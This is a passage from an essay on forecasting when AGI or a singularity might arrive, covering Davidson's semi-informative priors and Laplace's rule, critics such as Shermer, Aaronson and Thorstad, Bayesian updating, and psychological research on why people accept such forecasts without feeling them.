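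The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied a similar problem, the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is how often it has risen before. His rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next try is therefore 1/(n + 2).

Before any tries, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success. Davidson thought this absurd for AGI, since it implies that the founders of the field should have expected to succeed within ten years with 91% probability. He replaced the 50% with a lower first-year chance, 1/N. In the simplest version of his model, the chance after n failed years is

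1/(N + n)

The chance of failing next year is then (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the year after that (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. When we multiply these together, almost everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success in the next m years is

m/(N + n + m − 1)

If no AI system up to the end of 2026 counts as AGI, there will have been 70 years of failure, with 24 years left until the end of 2050. Laplace's rule, which sets the first-year chance of success at 1 in 2, then gives a 24/95 chance of AGI by the end of 2050, or about 25%. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, Davidson's central estimate, the chance is 24/393, or about 6%.

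| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance in the first 50 years | Chance by 2050, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 98% | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 34% | 12% |
| 1 in 300 | 14% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 2% |

Davidson chose his range, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals. He listed eleven that scientific fields had reached, in a median time of 75 years, and allowed for the list's omission of failures. He also considered famous mathematical conjectures, which have been resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. He admits that all these comparisons are weak and that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

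The model undermines the popular argument that AI must still be far off because people have been promising it for seventy years. If the chance of AGI in the first year was 1 in 300, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 370. The failures are also weak evidence that AGI is impossible. Someone who put the chance of that at 20% in 1956 should have raised it only to about 24%. To put the chance of AGI by 2050 below 2%, a person must have believed at the outset that it would probably take a thousand years or more. That belief could be right, but it needs support from something other than the seventy years of failure.

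Davidson also tried treating AGI as several separate achievements, all of them necessary. If we keep the chance of success in the first hundred years the same, this slightly raises the chance for the coming decades, because early success becomes less likely and the probability shifts later. We might expect it to lower the chance instead, as in Silver's six stages.

### Years, researchers or computers

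Counting each year as one trial assumes that success was as likely in 1960, when a handful of people worked on AI, as in 2026. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in all the research done so far, or in the computing power used for the largest AI system.

He set the chance per trial so that a typical research field, growing at 4.3% a year, would get the same answer as under the calendar count. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year, which packs roughly two and a half trials into each year. The seventy years then contain about 174 failures, and the 24 years to 2050 offer about 60 more chances:

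60/(300 + 174 + 59) ≈ 11%

So the estimate nearly doubles, from 6% to 11%, though the history is the same. If trials come at a steady rate, dividing each year into more trials moves the estimate towards Laplace's 25%, because the low starting chance matters less.

Computing power made an even larger difference. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research and 15% when he counted computing power. He expected the largest training run of 2036 to use between two thousand and two million times as much computing power as the largest of 2020. He also gave half the weight to models that start counting only when computers approached the power of the brain, which excludes most of the early failures.

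The choice of what to count as a trial can change the forecast dramatically. If one trial is a year of one researcher's work, and the total amount of research keeps growing by 11% a year, the next 24 years will contain about eleven times as much AI research as everything since 1956. Laplace's rule then gives AGI by 2050 a 92% chance, instead of the 25% it gives when each trial is a calendar year. Someone who thinks AGI mainly needs computing power should count computing power, and someone who thinks it needs rare flashes of insight should perhaps count years. Choosing a trial therefore requires an opinion about how AI works, which the isolated observer was supposed not to have.

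Davidson's full mixture of models put the probability of AGI by 2050 at 11%, and Epoch AI sets this beside the 47% for transformative AI from Cotra's comparison with the brain. The figures differ mostly because the models use different evidence. In 2021 Davidson warned that his near-term figures were too high, because his model didn't account for how far the systems of the day were from AGI. By December 2026 the same omission makes the model's estimates too low, since they don't reflect agents that do a day's programming or prove famous theorems.

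### Prophets and special times

A different objection is that a singularity by 2050 would make our time suspiciously important. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, wrote in Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* (2012) that he is suspicious of prophets who expect the biggest event in history within their own lifetimes. He appealed to the Copernican principle, the idea that we aren't special, and wished a futurist would for once name the year 2525 or 7510.

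This is a fair warning about motives, though the dated predictions that researchers have collected don't cluster just before the predictors' deaths. As an argument about probability, it has a gap because it treats our period as if it were picked at random from all of human history. A random 24-year period would almost certainly not contain the arrival of superhuman machines, but ours comes shortly after the invention of the computer, and nobody could have built such a machine before that.

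A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that more people ask when AI will arrive as the event approaches. If their number grows exponentially until AI arrives, half of everyone who ever asks will do so during the last doubling, so a typical asker should expect to be close to AI's arrival. The argument deserves little weight, because interest in AI might also boom and then collapse without AI arriving, but it weakens the assumption that it would be a strange coincidence for us to live near the event.

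*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) gives a more careful argument. Its title comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought we live at the most important time in history. MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that this is probably not the most influential time, meaning the time when a given amount of money or effort, spent directly, can be expected to do the most good. Civilisation could last a very long time, and if it lasts 10,000 centuries, the chance that ours is the most influential is 1 in 10,000 before considering other evidence. People have also become better at improving the future as their knowledge has grown, so their successors will probably be better still. MacAskill accepts that there are strong arguments that this century is unusually influential, but doesn't think they make it likely to be the most influential.

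Good evidence can overcome very long odds. A particular lottery ticket has a one in millions chance of winning, but a newspaper report of the winning number is usually enough to convince us that it won. But arguments about the future of AI are much less reliable than newspaper reports of lottery results, so MacAskill's starting odds have some force. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) criticises both of MacAskill's arguments and finds his definition of influence ambiguous.

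MacAskill's question about how influential the present is differs from the question of whether a singularity will come by 2050. A singularity could arrive in 2045 without anyone having been able to steer it, and then the years before it wouldn't have been especially influential. His argument bears more on whether a donor should spend now or invest for later than on when machines will surpass people.

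Karnofsky, in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, admits that the strangeness of living at such a time was probably the biggest reason he doubted these arguments for years. He replies that the other views are no less strange. If people spread through the galaxy only after 100,000 years, instead of soon after an explosion this century, the two dates would still fall on the same pixel of a timeline of the galaxy's billions of years, and we would still be among the very first people. Karnofsky gives more than a 50% chance that people never spread through the galaxy, but thinks that being nearly certain of this would require remarkable confidence about the limits of technology, the choices of our descendants or their extinction.

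Karnofsky's argument answers Shermer's objection reasonably well, because if every theory implies that we live in an unusual era, that implication is no reason to reject any one of them. But the argument doesn't support the 2050 date. The 24 years until then are only about one four-thousandth of Karnofsky's 100,000 years, so a person could agree with everything he says about the galaxy and still expect nothing remarkable before 2100.

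### "The Singularity Is Far"

Shermer himself forecast that AI is centuries away from matching human intelligence. He pointed out that scientists had mapped the whole nervous system of a roundworm and still didn't understand how it "thinks". After reading Kurzweil's 2005 book, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2008) wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* that he would have guessed human-level AI was "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

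His main reason was that researchers couldn't yet answer much easier questions that they would probably have to settle first. Mathematicians, likewise, can state a problem exactly and still have no idea how far they are from solving it. He also thought that the further away a goal is, the more likely people are to discover that it was the wrong one. His own work on AI had taught him little about intelligence, though he had learned a good deal about making robots pass a ball.

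Another of Aaronson's reasons follows the same logic as the arguments about special times but leads to a gloomier conclusion. If most civilisations grow exponentially until they destroy themselves, most people who ever live will live close to the end. Our time might therefore be special because of a coming catastrophe rather than a singularity. Aaronson treated this only as a check on optimism.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson had confused not knowing how to build AI with knowing that it was far off. A problem feels very hard to anyone who can't solve it, whether the solution is five years away or five hundred. He said that powered flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years away or impossible when they were five years away.

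Yudkowsky's argument is the stronger one here. If even the best mathematicians can't judge how far there is to go, that is a reason to distrust every estimate, including "centuries". The Navier–Stokes problem was solved about a year after experts were asked whether AI would help to solve any problem of its kind by 2040. Shermer's roundworm argument has a similar weakness, because developers have built very capable systems without first working out how brains produce thought. But Yudkowsky's reply only removes a reason to expect AI late, without giving a reason to expect it soon.

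Aaronson also doubted that superhuman minds would be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. Above a certain threshold, every computer can simulate every other, though perhaps more slowly, so he thought people might be able to follow such minds in extreme slow motion. This is a good objection to the most mystical versions of the singularity. It matters less for the practical question, because a mind running ten thousand times faster than ours would do a century of thinking in under four days.

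His post explained why he wasn't spending his life worrying about the singularity. In 2022 he took leave from the University of Texas to work on AI safety at OpenAI, and he has since said that AI advanced much faster than he had expected.

The philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, was even more dismissive, calling the whole singularity story wrong. His best evidence was that his grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, a far greater change than he had seen since his own birth in 1956. This is a good argument against Kurzweil's claim that all technology is accelerating, but not against Good's argument, which requires only that machines can improve machines.

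Nordmann's better point is that experts are quick to attack extraordinary claims in their own subject but have to take claims from other subjects largely on faith. A forecast of a singularity combines chip design, neuroscience and economics, so weak links between them are easy to miss. But people who dismiss the forecast have the same problem, because they aren't experts in all three subjects either.

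### How much evidence is enough?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) puts the burden of proof on believers. He argues that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low probability before the evidence comes in, require extraordinary evidence. The claim he disputes is that runaway growth will continue until machines exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice. In one model he quotes, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks we should give the idea a low probability until believers supply many excellent reasons to expect such growth.

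The principle is correct, but it doesn't determine how low the starting probability should be. The calculations above give a rough range. The waiting-time models in the table give a 2% to 25% chance of AGI by 2050, and Nielsen's moderate ranges give his other two steps a joint chance of 6% to 64%. Multiplying the low ends gives about 0.1%, and multiplying the high ends gives 16%. Using 11% for AGI and 30% for the rest gives about 3%. The need to finish every step by 2050 lowers these figures a little, and the chance that a singularity might come by another route raises them a little.

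Evidence then multiplies the odds of a singularity by 2050. If something is ten times as likely to happen in a world heading for one by that date as in a world that isn't, seeing it multiplies the odds by ten.

| Starting probability | After evidence that favours a singularity 10 to 1 | After evidence that favours it 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 3% | 24% | 76% |
| 16% | 66% | 95% |

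Nobody can measure how strongly recent AI progress favours a singularity. Suppose that by 2026 AI would be doing a day's programming unaided and noticeably speeding up AI research in half of the worlds heading for a singularity, but in only one in twenty of the others. Seeing that progress would then multiply the odds of a singularity by ten. Someone who thinks such progress is common in worlds where AI later stalls would multiply the odds by much less.

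Any probability from about 1% to well over half is therefore reasonable. Someone who wants to go far below 1% has to start with a lower probability than any in the table or explain why recent progress counts for little. Thorstad's arguments about bottlenecks and ideas getting harder to find are the right kind of support, whether or not they succeed. The strangeness of the conclusion is not a further reason to go lower, because the starting probability already accounts for it. Someone who is 95% sure of a singularity by 2050 has just as much to explain, since even the most generous starting point in the table would require evidence favouring a singularity by 100 to 1.

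## Why an argument can convince without being felt

Someone can put the chance of a singularity by 2050 at 40%, defend that figure well, and then choose a pension plan for 2060 without thinking about the singularity. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several explanations for such gaps between belief and behavior. Good experiments support some of them, but those experiments studied subjects such as loans and epidemics, so applying the explanations to AI is partly guesswork.

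### Head and gut

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computing power Cotra used, describes taking the danger of AI seriously without feeling it in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He first heard that AI might be a danger to humanity at a picnic in 2013. He laughed and mentioned the film *I, Robot*. Later he read the arguments, found them strong enough to take seriously, and went to work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but the danger still felt abstract. He remembers looking at farmland from a bus and wondering whether he was supposed to think that computers would cover it all one day. Some people he met through this work were deeply frightened or depressed, but he writes of many others that "their head was convinced, but not their gut". By "gut" he means what a person feels and expects without reasoning, and these people still expected normality.

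Carlsmith is writing about the danger that AI will kill everyone, so not everything he reports applies to a date for the singularity. Fear might stop people from picturing their own deaths, for example, but many people who expect a singularity look forward to it. The expectation of normality does apply, because a transformed world in 2050 would be abnormal whether it turned out well or badly. He also reports that he still processes the word "singularity" in "an abstract part of my mind", separate from concrete things like the dirty car outside his window.

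He compares this with war and death. A young man leaving for the trenches might have agreed that they would be horrible and that he would probably watch friends die. But with flags and smiling relatives around him, he didn't really expect it. Everyone knows they will die someday, yet a doctor who gives a patient months to live can change how the patient sees everything. The second case is closer to the question about 2050, because the patient already knew what would happen and learned only when. A forecast such as "probably by the 2040s" is much vaguer than a doctor's estimate and can't be based on many earlier cases, as the doctor's is, which may be part of why it has less effect.

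### Habits and half-understood beliefs

In 2008 the philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced the word "alief" for an automatic, habitual response that can conflict with what a person believes. One of her examples is the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe the glass will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, but they tremble anyway. When the walkway was new, The Christian Science Monitor's *At Grand Canyon skywalk, controversial twist on eco-tourism* described visitors who hesitated where the floor turned to glass and felt vertigo in their first steps. Once they were comfortable, some jumped up and down.

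The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues produced a milder conflict in the laboratory in 1986. People saw sugar go into two bottles, then stuck a sugar label on one and a cyanide label on the other. They knew both bottles held sugar, but they were less willing to taste it from the one with the cyanide label. Rozin's group found a similar reluctance in 1990, even when the bottle was labeled as *not* containing cyanide.

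For someone who expects a singularity, the alief would be a set of habits formed in a world where each year resembles the last. Visitors to the walkway can lose their fear within minutes because they feel the glass hold at every step. Nobody can visit 2045 and come back, so experience never corrects the habits. The comparison is imperfect because visitors to the walkway have a strong feeling that opposes their belief, while people like those Carlsmith met describe very little feeling at all.

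The anthropologist Dan Sperber's distinction between intuitive and reflective beliefs describes the missing feeling better. Intuitive beliefs come from perception and spontaneous inference, and people use them freely in all their thinking. Reflective beliefs rest on an argument or an authority, and people may hold them without fully understanding them. In Sperber's best-known example, the Dorze of Ethiopia told him that leopards are Christian animals that observe the fasts of the church, but they guarded their livestock just as carefully on fast days. Someone who has read Cotra's report may similarly be ready to say that transformative AI will probably arrive by 2050 without using that belief when thinking about other things.

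A 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil shows how the two kinds of belief can conflict. American students said that God can attend to everything at once. But when they retold short stories about God from memory, many described him finishing with one prayer before turning to the next. Barrett later found a similar pattern among Hindus in northern India.

Gendler's and Sperber's ideas lead to different predictions about planning. If an alief is the cause, people should account for AI whenever they sit down to calculate, and forget about it only in unreflective moments. If the belief is merely reflective, AI should be missing from their careful plans as well, such as a retirement spreadsheet that runs to 2070 and assumes ordinary wages. Neither Gendler nor Sperber was writing about AI timelines, so applying their ideas here is conjecture.

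### Nothing to picture

Carlsmith had trouble picturing what he was supposed to believe. He imagined flames and charred cities when he thought about nuclear war, and sores and protective suits when he thought about engineered diseases, but for AI he could only come up with tiny robots, which he wasn't good at imagining. One night at the institute he asked a passing colleague how to picture AI killing people, and the colleague said "whirling knives". A singularity in Vinge's sense is even harder to picture, because it is the point past which nobody can see.

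In a 1985 experiment by the psychologist Steven Sherman and colleagues, students read about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus, and some tried to imagine having it. Doing so made them think they were more likely to catch the disease if its symptoms were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely if the symptoms were vague, such as an inflamed liver. If the same is true of AI, someone who tries and fails to picture 2050 could end up less convinced. The result may not apply, though, because a disease on campus is a much more ordinary prospect than a singularity.

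Carlsmith's experience with language models fits this explanation well. He knew the models were improving quickly and expected the improvement to continue, but part of him was surprised when he first used the new models of 2023. He realised that he had never pictured simply talking to an AI, even though he had used Apple's voice assistant, Siri, and only had to imagine a cleverer one.

Something similar happened with the idea that we might be living in a computer simulation. A friend told him that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he agreed. Months later he saw a picture from an experiment in which 25 AI characters held a Valentine's Day party in a game-like town. The picture made him feel that he was more likely to be in a simulation himself, although he had already been nearly sure that someone would build such a thing.

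In both cases his information barely changed, but the picture became much clearer and his feelings changed with it. This suggests that he had felt little before more because he lacked a clear picture than because the argument was weak. But the evidence is one man's memory of his own reactions, and he already had a theory about them when he wrote them down.

Some futures are easy to picture and still feel false. Yudkowsky describes an "absurdity heuristic", the rule of thumb that anything very untypical is improbable. It works well for stories about talking dogs, but badly when the world is about to change beyond its usual range. When Carlsmith laughed at the picnic, he had a picture in mind, from *I, Robot*, and it seems to have made the idea funny.

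The closest well-known experiments are about judging probability by resemblance. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had been a politically active student, and asked which was more probable: that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and a feminist. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Other psychologists have reproduced the result many times, though fewer people make the mistake when the question asks how many women out of a hundred fit each description.

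AI researchers may also have judged by resemblance when they predicted that machines would do every human task twelve years before AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. But the absurdity heuristic better explains why people reject the argument than why they accept it and feel nothing. In someone who accepts it, the heuristic could at most leave a suspicion that there must be a mistake somewhere.

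### Whether distance makes things abstract

The year 2050 is also a long way off. According to construal level theory, people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, unlikely, or remote from themselves. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year beforehand, a guest thinks about well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. In the same way, someone might think of 2050 as "an age of abundance" without considering how they would spend an ordinary day.

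The classic experiment, which Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope published in 1998, had only 32 participants, who imagined doing 19 everyday things either tomorrow or next year and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". Those who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions, by 0.92 standard deviations, a very large difference.

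Calderon and colleagues repeated this experiment, and a later one about distance in space, in 78 laboratories with 11,775 participants. They added two new experiments of the same type. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, and a positive number supports the theory.

| Kind of distance | What participants imagined | Original result | Result in the 78 laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
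| Time | Acting tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | A new home in a nearby or a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend whose move was 95% or 5% likely | none | 0.03 |
| Social | A similar or a very different person acting | none | −0.27 |

People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow. An experiment would need nearly 5,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, but the median earlier experiment had 70. The negative social result came from a flaw in the test, because the abstract descriptions also sound more flattering and people gave them to characters who resembled themselves. That effect disappeared once the researchers corrected for this.

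Earlier attempts had given mixed results. *An Investigation of Abstract Construal on Impression Formation*, by McCarthy, Hartnett and colleagues, tested in several laboratories whether calling someone "warm" or "cold" matters more when that person seems distant. Calderon and colleagues list this study among the replications that found either no significant effect or the opposite effect.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a published reply defending the theory, objects that many participants in the replication were inattentive or not native speakers, that some translations changed the meaning, and that the instructions were weak or confusing. It also presents a reanalysis and a new study that both found an effect of distance in time. Inattention is probably not the main problem. About a fifth of the participants in the time experiment couldn't say afterwards when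 they had been asked to imagine acting, but the estimate was still 0.08 without them. The complaint about translations is harder to assess from the published averages.

Even if the defenders were clearly proved right, that would prove little about 2050, because the participants only thought about locking a door at some point in the next year. The test also measured which descriptions they preferred, not whether the event felt real. And distance in time alone can't explain why some people who expect superhuman AI within two or three years say they don't feel it either.

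Robin Hanson built on construal level theory to distinguish "near" from "far" thinking. In his account, people make practical choices in a near mode and think about distant matters in a far mode, where they care more about ideals and how they look to others. A person could therefore argue sincerely over dinner for a singularity in 2045 and ignore it when buying a house the next morning. Many readers will recognise this, but the replication has removed much of the experimental support for Hanson's explanation, which is now mostly conjecture.

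### Curves that people see as lines

Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate compound growth, has much stronger evidence. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people several years of an exponentially growing series and asked them to guess its value for 1979. Ninety percent of them guessed less than half the correct value.

Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give an example with yearly values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Five years later the value should be 22,026. They describe how people extrapolate with a formula:

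prediction = last value × (αe^(βb))^years

Here b is the true growth rate, which is 1 in the example, β is the share of it that people take into account, and α is a personal adjustment. In the 1975 experiments β was about 0.2 for most people who saw numbers and only 0.04 for those who saw graphs. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, the prediction is

148 × e^(0.2 × 5) ≈ 402

People make a much smaller error when the numbers go down. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students in Utrecht series of shrinking numbers, and the typical β rose to between 0.5 and 0.7. The best quarter of the students got the answers right. The argument from computing power may therefore be easier to grasp as a falling price than as rising performance, even though the trend is the same.

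People underestimate exponential growth even when they aren't predicting the future, so a sensible expectation that growth will stop can't fully explain their low guesses. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants in March 2020 guessed the number of cases on each of the past five days. They remembered the growth as nearly a straight line and underestimated it by about 46%. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people predicted the course of an epidemic from charts and also underestimated it. Their predictions were close to correct when the chart used a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up multiplies the number of cases by the same factor.

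The bias seems to affect people's finances too. In 1983 a US government survey asked household heads how much they would repay in total if they bought $1,000 of furniture in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. The most common repayment answer was $1,200. That looks like 20% interest, but the buyer pays back part of the debt every month, so the true rate is 35%. Stango and Zinman's *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink* reports that more than 99% of the errors were underestimates of the rate. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) found that households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after allowing for many other differences.

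Levy and Tasoff point out in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* that a single unpaid survey question is a crude measure of how well people understand compounding. They gave a representative sample of Americans ten questions and paid them for accurate answers. About a third of the sample ignored compounding completely. People who understood it fully had accumulated 55–90% more assets than those who ignored it, after allowing for income, education and age. This correlation doesn't show that understanding compounding led people to save more, since people with savings have more reason to learn about interest.

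Levy and Tasoff describe the error with one number, a, which is 1 for someone who sees compound growth correctly and 0 for someone who sees a straight line. For growth at a constant rate i over T years, the person expects the total to multiply by

(1 + ai)^T + (1 − a) × i × T

Suppose the economy grew by 20% a year from 2026 to 2050.

| Accuracy (a) | Who has it | How many times larger the economy seems to become by 2050 |
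|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who calculates correctly | 80 |
| 0.6 | The median American in the study | 17 |
| 0 | About a third of the sample | 6 |

People who know about exponential growth bias can still have it. The participants in *Intuition and exponential growth* were highly educated and aware of the bias, but they vastly underestimated how much a cut in the growth rate would achieve. They did better when the question gave doubling times, but a reader who knows that AI time horizons double every few months may still expect far too little from the next two years.

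This explanation has the best experimental support, but it covers only part of the problem. It applies to arguments about curves, such as those from economic growth and computing power, and has little to do with surveys in which experts name a year. It also explains why an intuitive guess is too low, but not why a person who has calculated the right answer would fail to feel it. There is some hope on that point, because people in the coronavirus study became more willing to support social distancing after their misperception was corrected. However, they could also see hospitals filling up on the news, which may have made the threat easier to feel.

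### When nobody else reacts

People also look at one another to decide whether to be alarmed. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a room while smoke came through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two people secretly working for the experimenters, who ignored it. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues reviewed later experiments on bystanders and confirmed that people are generally less likely to help when others are present, although the effect is weaker in clearly dangerous emergencies.

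Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to AI in 2017, arguing that no single event would make it socially acceptable to react. Someone who expects a singularity in the 2040s sees banks offering thirty-year mortgages, colleagues planning their retirement, and bond prices that suggest certainty of an explosion is not widespread. If seeing others carry on as normal keeps the date from feeling real, people who join a group that takes it seriously should start to feel it, even without hearing new arguments.

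Carlsmith's account is some evidence against this. He worked among people who studied the dangers of AI for a living, yet he and many others he met felt little. But people who study a danger still follow ordinary routines, so they may not have looked alarmed. The smoke experiment also lasted only minutes and measured what people did, not what they felt, so applying it to an event decades away is a guess, though a reasonable one.

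### What people do about their own timelines

Ordinary behaviour is weaker evidence of disbelief than it appears. Suppose a worker without AI on their mind would save half of their lifetime earnings for retirement. They then come to think that there is a probability p that savings will make no difference by the time they retire, because everyone will be either rich or dead. Under a standard assumption, that each 1% rise in spending is worth the same however rich a person is, the best share to save becomes

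(1 − p)/(2 − p)

If p is 40%, the worker should save 37.5% of their earnings instead of 50%. A change of that size could easily go unnoticed if the worker also had a new baby. If p is 90%, the share falls to about 9%, which the worker's family would notice. If the worker instead fears that machines will push down wages while savings keep their value, they should save more than before.

Careers are just as hard to interpret. Scott Aaronson's move into AI safety work suggests that his career followed his beliefs, but Charles Jones joined Anthropic while expecting AI's economic effects to take decades. To measure the gap properly, researchers would have to ask people for their timelines, track their savings and careers, and compare how those who changed their minds behaved before and after.

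Using a powerful system might make the future feel more real, as it did for Carlsmith in 2023. But he also noticed that an achievement which sounded frightening in advance can seem harmless once it has happened, because the person hearing about it is still in the same apartment and still has back pain. One of his examples was AI winning the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and most people's working day didn't change. A new system can give people the picture they lacked, but they also get used to it, as visitors get used to the glass over the canyon. His account doesn't establish which effect is usually stronger.

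Feeling a belief more strongly doesn't necessarily make people act on it, either. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reply to Carlsmith, is by a student who had always been good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel. When his feelings caught up with his beliefs about AI, at about the same time as he fully realised that he would die, he became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work, postponed exams and ran his university's effective altruism group badly. But he also examined his beliefs about AI more closely and thought that his opinions on AI safety improved slightly. He had a history of obsessive rumination and other difficulties at the time, so his case may be unusual.

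## Whether disbelief felt in the gut is evidence

Suppose someone calculates a 50% chance of a singularity by 2050 but can't believe it in everyday life. Their disbelief could be a sign that the calculation is wrong, in which case they should lower the 50%, or a habit formed in a stable world, which they should ignore. When Carlsmith began working on the dangers of AI, he leaned towards treating such disbelief as evidence, but he has moved towards seeing it as a habit. He still thinks that people who don't feel or act on what they say they believe should ask why.

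### Why the feeling might be right

Intuition can contain knowledge that nobody has put into words. A mechanic who has heard thousands of engines and learned which ones failed may sense that an engine is about to fail without being able to say why. Someone who has spent thirty years in large companies may find it incredible that AI will transform the economy in five years, because they have watched many software projects run late, and a growth model leaves those projects out.

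Disbelief also protects people from clever arguments. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his theories about the planets. The book seemed obviously correct, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Alexander stopped going back and forth when he read other eccentric historians, who were equally convincing and contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, accepted the professors' views, and stopped listening to anyone else on the subject.

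His reasoning follows from Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A convincing argument is evidence only if true arguments convince you more often than false ones. Suppose someone gives a singularity by 2050 a 3% probability, then finds an argument for it convincing. They should stay at 3% if false arguments convince them as often as true ones, but rise to about 6% if false arguments convince them half as often.

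Alexander applies this defence only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. Arguments for a singularity partly fit that description. Few people can check an estimate of the returns to AI research, and the 1960 "doomsday" formula matched two thousand years of population figures before it failed. But when Alexander rejected Velikovsky's theories, he deferred to the professors, not to his own gut feeling. Someone who deferred to AI researchers in the same way would accept their median survey estimate of 2042 for human-level machine intelligence, a date most people also find hard to believe.

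In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere worries about which arguments people get to hear. Sempere says a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments for alarm about AI, while no group has spent as long looking for arguments against, because people who think the idea is silly go and do something else. A member of his forecasting group compares this with Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders of the faith far outnumber full-time opponents and so have a ready answer to most objections.

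Sempere adds that newcomers tend to have different objections, so an enthusiast can win every conversation without ever facing all the objections together. Suppose there are twenty objections, each serious enough to sink the case, and the enthusiast's reply to each has a 90% chance of being right. If the replies are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

Real objections are rarely that decisive, and many would only change the predicted date. But the example shows why winning one argument after another is weaker evidence than it feels.

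Sempere also distrusts long chains of reasoning that use vague concepts. He compares them to the argument for a land value tax. Nobody can make more land, so in theory taxing its value shouldn't distort anyone's decisions. The argument looks sound, but it runs into trouble when somebody has to measure what the land is worth. The concept of "intelligence" may cause similar trouble in arguments about AI, since a claim that holds for an arbitrarily intelligent machine may not hold for the systems of the next ten or thirty years.

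He wants to give weight to the unease itself, partly because the reasons he can state for it may be rationalisations. Even so, he gave a 40% chance that advanced, power-seeking AI would be feasible by 2070. His point about selection is a good reason to discount the arguments, but it applies equally to someone who feels no disbelief, so it doesn't show that the feeling has detected a flaw.

### A feeling that would be there either way

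The case against trusting disbelief is that people would probably feel it whether or not a singularity was coming, because the years before one could look much like the years that formed their habits. Carlsmith quotes Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who says that calling the danger from AI abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935 because it hadn't happened yet.

Suppose 90% of people would feel disbelief if the forecast were false, and 80% would feel it if the forecast were true. For someone who starts at 50% and feels disbelief, the chance that the forecast is true becomes

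(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40 / 0.85 ≈ 47%

The feeling lowers the credence by only three points. It would matter far more if people seldom felt disbelief about true forecasts:

| Chance of disbelief if the forecast is false | Chance of disbelief if it is true | Credence after feeling disbelief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 47% |
| 90% | 45% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% | 9% |

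Nobody has measured these percentages for AI, but the first row is the most plausible. The last row requires more than nine in ten people to feel the truth of a correct forecast decades in advance. Carlsmith's example of death suggests that they wouldn't, since everyone will die but most people seldom feel that they will.

A more specific feeling can carry more information. If an engineer who has built power stations feels that a forecast assumes they can be built too quickly, the feeling draws on relevant experience and points to a step that someone can check. If the disbelief is only about how strange the conclusion is, a low starting probability already accounts for that. Similarly, someone who would dread AI whether or not a singularity was near learns very little from that dread about whether one is.

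### How far a credence can expect to rise

Carlsmith gives the feeling little weight, but he thinks people can learn something by asking how they expect to feel later. Many people become much more worried about AI each time they try a new model, even when they expected it to be that good. If they can foresee the worry, they should already have taken it into account.

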